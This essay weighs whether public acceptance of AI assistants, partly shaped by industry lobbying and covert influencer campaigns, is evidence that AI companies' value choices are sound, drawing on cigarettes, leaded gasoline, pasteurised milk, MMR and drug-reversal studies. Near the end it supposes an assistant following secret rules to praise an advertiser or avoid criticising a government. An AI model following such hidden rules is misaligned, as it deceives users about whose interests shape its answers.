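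This explanation doesn't fit the dates well. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, before OpenAI existed and when no government was close to regulating AI. No one has produced an internal document in which an executive calls the danger remote. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies secretly agreed on the strategy, and thinks they probably noticed that the message worked and kept using it. Obsolete quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

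Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction do not distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Some headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, some described present harms and others described benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more. Legislators have limited time and may be easier to distract than survey respondents, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act covered discrimination in hiring and credit as well as risks from the most powerful models.

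An executive who sincerely warns about AI can still benefit from the warning. When a company that presents itself as unusually careful says AI may be catastrophic, people may conclude that this company should be the one to build it. The warning would then increase trust in the company even while reducing approval of AI. Hiscott mentions this possibility, and Baum foresaw something similar in 2018. For a company that claims the right to choose an AI's values, this trust may matter more than public enthusiasm for chatbots.

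How AI companies act when heeding a warning would hurt their business is better evidence of their motives than the warning itself. A company that believes its own warnings should be willing to accept binding rules, including rules about present harms, and to delay a profitable release. It should also report specific faults in products it already sells, since it can announce a vague, distant threat without hurting its business.

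By these standards the record is mixed. OpenAI's executives have called for federal safety rules, while money from its president, Greg Brockman, helped to elect opponents of such rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation". Brockman has written that being in favour of AI does not mean being against regulation. OpenAI also supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, then withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill after employees objected. Anthropic has published damaging test results for its own models and paid for a campaign in favour of stricter laws, but it continues to build and sell those models.

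### Campaigns by the industry's critics

People who want the public to worry more about AI also run organised campaigns, and some of their money comes from the AI industry. Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections to support candidates who favour stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Transformer notes that Public First Action described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a technology company worth $380 billion. That description could easily have misled voters about who was funding the group.

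HR NEWS (2026) likewise says in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the side calling for tougher rules has its own transparency problem. UA.News says in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost.

The best-known group outside electoral politics is the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium. Its largest donor is the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. In 2017 it backed a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill students. The film is fiction and would frighten people just as much if such drones could never be built, a weakness it shares with Meta's dancing couple. But at the end the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues, under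 his own name, that the technology is within reach, a claim viewers can check.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. OpenAI is well placed to detect such operations, but it also benefits if opposition to AI looks foreign, so someone independent needs to confirm its claim.

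There is little sign that campaigners produced most of the public's fear of AI. If they had, polls showing disapproval would be as unreliable a guide to AI's merits as polls showing approval of a well-advertised cigarette. But concern was already more common than excitement in 2021, before most of these campaigns existed, and people have their own reasons to worry about their jobs and electricity bills. Coxon's resignation message drew more than 100 million views on X within a day. Obsolete remarks that if paid campaigns could achieve that, the AI industry would have a better image.

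### Attempted manufacture

AI companies and their investors have mostly paid for ordinary advertising and lobbying, on a very large scale. But Build American AI's payments to influencers and its vendors' fake accounts are attempts to manufacture acceptance. The campaign does not appear to have produced that acceptance, since Americans like AI less than they did before it began. Lobbyists can still succeed without public support. The candidates Leading the Future backed won 41 of their 48 races, though many had safe seats, and a group can block a law in Congress with only a minority of senators.

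Americans do accept the assistant itself, as something to use and often to rely on. They began to accept it before the advertising increased, mostly because they found it useful. Flattery may explain some of their trust, but nobody knows how much.

This judgement depends on what outsiders can see. The internal documents that exposed the cigarette companies took decades to come out. The AI companies' internal documents may turn out to be much less incriminating, but very few outsiders have read them.

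## How much can three reversals show about AI?

Writers who use cigarettes, leaded gasoline and social media as a warning about AI chose them because they ended badly. The three cases therefore can't show how often the public is wrong about a heavily promoted product. Nobody has counted such products, and three failures would be alarming among five of them but not among three hundred.

Some of the sources behind the comparison have the same bias. Olivia Guest drew partly on the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In every case in the first volume, authorities had early warnings and failed to act, according to Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

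### Products that deserved their acceptance

Pasteurised milk also began as a heavily promoted product that some people distrusted. Around 1900, raw milk spread tuberculosis and typhoid in many cities, and heating the milk killed the bacteria. Health officials and philanthropists campaigned for pasteurisation. Large dairies also stood to profit from it, because they could afford the equipment and the milk kept longer. Opponents said that heating spoiled the milk's food value and would let dairies sell dirty milk. American cities began to require pasteurisation anyway, and most people still drink pasteurised milk, with good reason.

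A shopper in 1930 who trusted a dairy's advertisements may have known no more about bacteria than a smoker in 1960 knew about tar. The shopper's trust was better placed mainly because doctors who had no financial interest in milk had reached the same conclusion as the dairies.

### When the public lost trust by mistake

People can also turn against a product that deserves their trust. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in The Lancet suggesting that the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, might be linked to autism. The paper described only 12 children and relied on parents' or doctors' memories of when symptoms began. Fewer British parents then had their children vaccinated, as Hansen and Tickner recount. Large studies later found no link, and in 2004 ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its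 findings.

In 2000 the vaccine dispute would have looked much like the start of the cigarette story, with a medical journal casting doubt on a familiar product and its defenders insisting that it was safe. Later research showed that the defenders were right. It also emerged that Wakefield had been taking money from a lawyer who hoped to sue the vaccine's makers, and had not disclosed this in the paper. His case shows that people with an interest in the outcome can manufacture distrust as well as acceptance.

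A reversal in public opinion doesn't by itself show that the earlier opinion was wrong. Medical evidence proves that people were wrong to think cigarettes were harmless, and it would still prove this if nobody had stopped smoking. Opinion of social media has also reversed, but researchers still disagree about its effects on teenagers, so it isn't yet clear how far the earlier opinion was wrong.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s to find what could have separated the true ones from the false at the time. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary work at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or campaigners. This pattern fits Alice Hamilton at Harvard and Yandell Henderson at Yale, who were right about leaded gasoline. But the pattern would have been a poor guide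 to the MMR scare, because Wakefield worked at a London teaching hospital and published in a leading journal.

### How many alarms are false?

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators act on dangers that don't exist. They collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction, most of them from a handful of works, several by critics of regulation. They counted four of these as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the feared risk was absent.

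| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Someone raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Of the four genuine false alarms, only saccharin and food irradiation involved a suspect product. Regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. The other two alarms were about diseases. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 it overestimated the threat from a corn disease.

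Like pasteurisation, food irradiation kills bacteria. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe at the doses it had reviewed, but many shoppers still didn't want it. Critics said irradiation would let producers hide poor hygiene, much as opponents had said pasteurisation would hide dirty milk.

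Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but this depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Without them, real risks outnumber false alarms by seven to one. If all 32 were harmless, and regulators had acted in each, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study had classed many risks as real without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

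Even a perfect classification would not show how often the public wrongly accepts a product, because the review started with alarms that somebody had called false. To find that rate, which is the one that matters for AI, a researcher would have to start with accepted products, including the many, such as zips and ballpoint pens, that hardly ever alarmed anyone. The review doesn't even count the MMR scare as a false alarm, because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

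### What medicine can add

Medicine comes closer to providing such a rate, because researchers often test treatments that doctors already use. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 reports of trials. Of these, 1,644 tested an established practice, and in 396 of those (about 24 per cent) the practice proved no better than an older or simpler alternative. For example, hormone therapy for women after the menopause was among the most commonly prescribed medications in the 1990s, but a large trial showed that it was unsuitable for preventing chronic disease.

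The true rate among all accepted practices may be lower than 24 per cent, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they already doubt. Systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies, had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. Many of the practices were useless rather than dangerous.

The rate also depends on what counts as a reversal. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) covers 222 drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a typical follow-up of about 12 years, 32 per cent received a serious new safety warning or left the market, but only three drugs left the market. The failure rate is therefore about one in three if serious new warnings count, and about one in seventy if only withdrawals do.

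These figures show that faults can take a long time to appear, but they don't transfer to AI assistants, because regulators reviewed the drugs before anyone could sell them. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a study in which only half of all new "black box" warnings, the most serious kind, came within seven years of a drug's introduction. ChatGPT has been available for less than four years.

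### What acceptance adds to a guess

The less people know about a product, the more it matters whether its popularity is informative. Suppose AI companies make 1,000 value choices, 800 sound and 200 unsound. Someone who knew nothing else about a particular choice would give it an 80 per cent chance of being sound. Now suppose the public accepts 90 per cent of the sound choices, or 720.

If the public also accepts 30 per cent of the 200 unsound choices, it accepts 60 of them. An accepted choice then has a 720 in 780 chance of being sound, or about 92 per cent. But if the companies are so good at winning people over that the public accepts 85 per cent of the unsound choices, it accepts 170 of them, and the chance falls to 720 in 890, or about 81 per cent, only one percentage point above the original estimate.

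When an industry manufactures public acceptance of a choice, that acceptance tells us nothing about whether the choice is sound, but the manufacturing doesn't show that the choice is bad. In the example, a person who discovers that the public would accept almost anything should return to the original estimate that the choice is 80 per cent likely to be sound. An effective measles vaccine would still work if its maker had advertised it dishonestly.

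The discovery that a company manipulated opinion may also be evidence that a choice was unsound, because a company with something to hide has more reason to manipulate opinion. If companies did this for 20 per cent of 800 sound choices and 50 per cent of 200 unsound ones, they would do it for 160 sound choices and 100 unsound ones. Discovering the manipulation would then lower the chance that a choice was sound from 80 per cent to about 62 per cent. These rates are invented, and if companies manipulated opinion equally often in both cases, the discovery would not change the chance that a choice was sound.

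Even when an industry has concealed a product's harms, the right response may be to make the product more safely rather than give it up. The European Environment Agency describes how workers and regulators did not at first learn of early findings that vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make PVC plastic, harmed workers and laboratory animals. After researchers published evidence that it caused a rare liver cancer, the industry quickly paid for cancer tests and later complied with much lower limits on workers' exposure. The hidden findings showed that workers needed protection, and manufacturers still make PVC from vinyl chloride.

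### Could anyone discover that an AI's values are wrong?

Whether smoking causes lung cancer is a question of fact, so later evidence could show that people who thought cigarettes harmless in 1950 were wrong. Evidence may never settle a dispute about what an AI should value in the same way.

Suppose half the people in a country think an AI assistant should explain the law on assisted dying to a terminally ill user who asks, and the other half think it should decline. Researchers could find out what users do after each response. Both sides could accept the findings and still disagree about what the assistant should do.

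Public opinion on this question might reverse by 2050. People would probably see the change as progress, but most generations think their moral views are better than their grandparents'. Some moral reversals do look like corrections. Nearly everyone now thinks earlier societies were wrong to accept slavery. Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths would say people came to recognise one, while others deny there was one to recognise. Either way, the case against slavery depends on moral argument and on what slavery did to enslaved people, not on the change in opinion.

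But decisions about safety involve values too. Hansen and Tickner give the example of nitrites, which protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, a rare but often fatal poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites could form cancer-causing compounds in the body. Chemistry can't determine how much cancer risk people should accept to avoid botulism, but it did make the choice much easier. American regulators made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, and within about a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the cancer-causing compounds.

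Many choices about an AI's values similarly depend on claims about their effects. A company might make its assistant refuse to discuss methods of suicide because it expects this to protect people. If research showed that the refusals drove desperate users to more dangerous sources, most people who had supported the rule would have a reason to reconsider. A company that found this out and kept quiet would be acting much like the makers of light cigarettes, even though the rule concerned values.

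Companies can also hide facts about who decides how an assistant behaves. A user might approve of all an assistant's published rules without knowing that the company also had a secret rule to speak well of a large advertiser, or to avoid criticising a government whose permission it needed for a data centre. Many users would withdraw their approval if they learned of such a rule. Its existence is a matter of fact, even though no experiment could settle how frank an assistant should be about that government.

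Later evidence can therefore settle fewer questions about AI's values than about cigarettes. This weakens any prediction that people will one day discover that today's values were wrong, but it does less to weaken the complaint that a company has won approval by hiding something.

### Buying a product and accepting its maker's authority

Even if AI assistants turned out to be as safe as pasteurised milk, their popularity would not give their makers authority over anyone. People who buy milk have not agreed to let the dairy decide what their children eat at school. When American cities made pasteurisation compulsory, the decision was up to public authorities. Dairies could supply evidence and lobby for the rule, but their sales gave them no power to impose it on everyone else.

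The precedents are mostly about safety, so none directly tests a company's claim to authority. Even in court, cigarette makers did not need to argue that smokers had authorised them to decide anything for the country.

A customer's agreement can still justify some of what a company does. Someone who reads an assistant's rules and then subscribes has little reason to complain when it follows them. A company also doesn't need the public's permission to build an assistant with a strong religious outlook for people who want one, just as a publisher doesn't need permission to print prayer books.

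Customers who accept an AI assistant can't agree to it on behalf of other people. Suppose a government office uses the assistant to advise people claiming unemployment benefits. The claimants did not choose it and have no other office to go to. If they object to how it treats them, the government owes them a justification, and it can't justify that treatment by pointing out that millions of people happily use the same assistant to write emails.

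### Warning signs

The histories of cigarettes, leaded gasoline and social media can't show how often public acceptance shaped by industry is later reversed, but they may help someone assessing AI recognize dangerous conditions. Four features separated these cases from ordinary promotion, though not every case had all four: companies concealed their own findings, controlled research, suppressed alternatives, and sold a product that people could not easily give up.

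| Warning sign | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed internal findings | Documented | Partly documented | Documented | Secrecy documented, but not a hidden finding of serious harm |
| Control of research | Documented | Documented | Partly documented | Funding and control of data documented |
| Suppressed alternatives | Alleged but not proved | Documented | Little evidence | Little evidence |
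| No easy exit | Addiction | Little unleaded fuel | Friends stay on the platform | Early signs of pressure at work and in education |

Hiscott reports that AI research was once relatively open but has become much more secretive since 2020. A company may keep its results private to protect trade secrets, so secrecy alone doesn't show that it knows of a danger. The complaint about OpenAI's economic research is more specific, but it is based on press reports.

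The evidence is stronger on research. AI companies pay for much of the research on AI, and only they can see most of what their users ask. Their scientists are also influential. Hiscott describes a study that found papers written entirely by industry researchers were about 73 per cent more likely to be highly cited than papers from purely academic teams. The companies' better equipment and larger budgets may explain much of this difference.

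The makers of leaded gasoline had more direct control over research, since a federal agency let them approve its manuscripts. Needleman and Gee write that Henderson refused to join that agency's study because General Motors was paying for it, and soon lost his long-standing contracts with the agency and Standard Oil. Nobody has documented an AI company having that kind of control over government research.

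AI companies also show little sign of suppressing alternatives. They criticise one another's products in public, and anyone with suitable equipment can download some models and change how they behave. Most individual users can switch assistants in a few minutes. That freedom is worth less to an employee whose firm has chosen the assistant, or to a student who feels unable to keep up without one.

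The covert promotion by contractors for Build American AI is the clearest misconduct documented so far, but it is not evidence that the industry is hiding a particular danger.

These warning signs also come from cases chosen because they ended badly, and good products can show some of them. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own medicines, including medicines that work. Once cities required pasteurisation, shoppers who wanted raw milk could not easily buy it. The signs are therefore better evidence of how far to trust the public's acceptance of a product than of whether the product is bad.

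A blank in the AI column may also mean only that nobody outside the companies has seen the evidence. The European Environment Agency points out that lawsuits let outsiders see much more of the tobacco industry than they can see of most industries. Someone who applied the same four tests to cigarette makers in 1960 would have known that the companies were paying for research, and might have noticed that none of it examined tobacco smoke. But they could not have seen the chemists' private reports, which were still in the companies' files.
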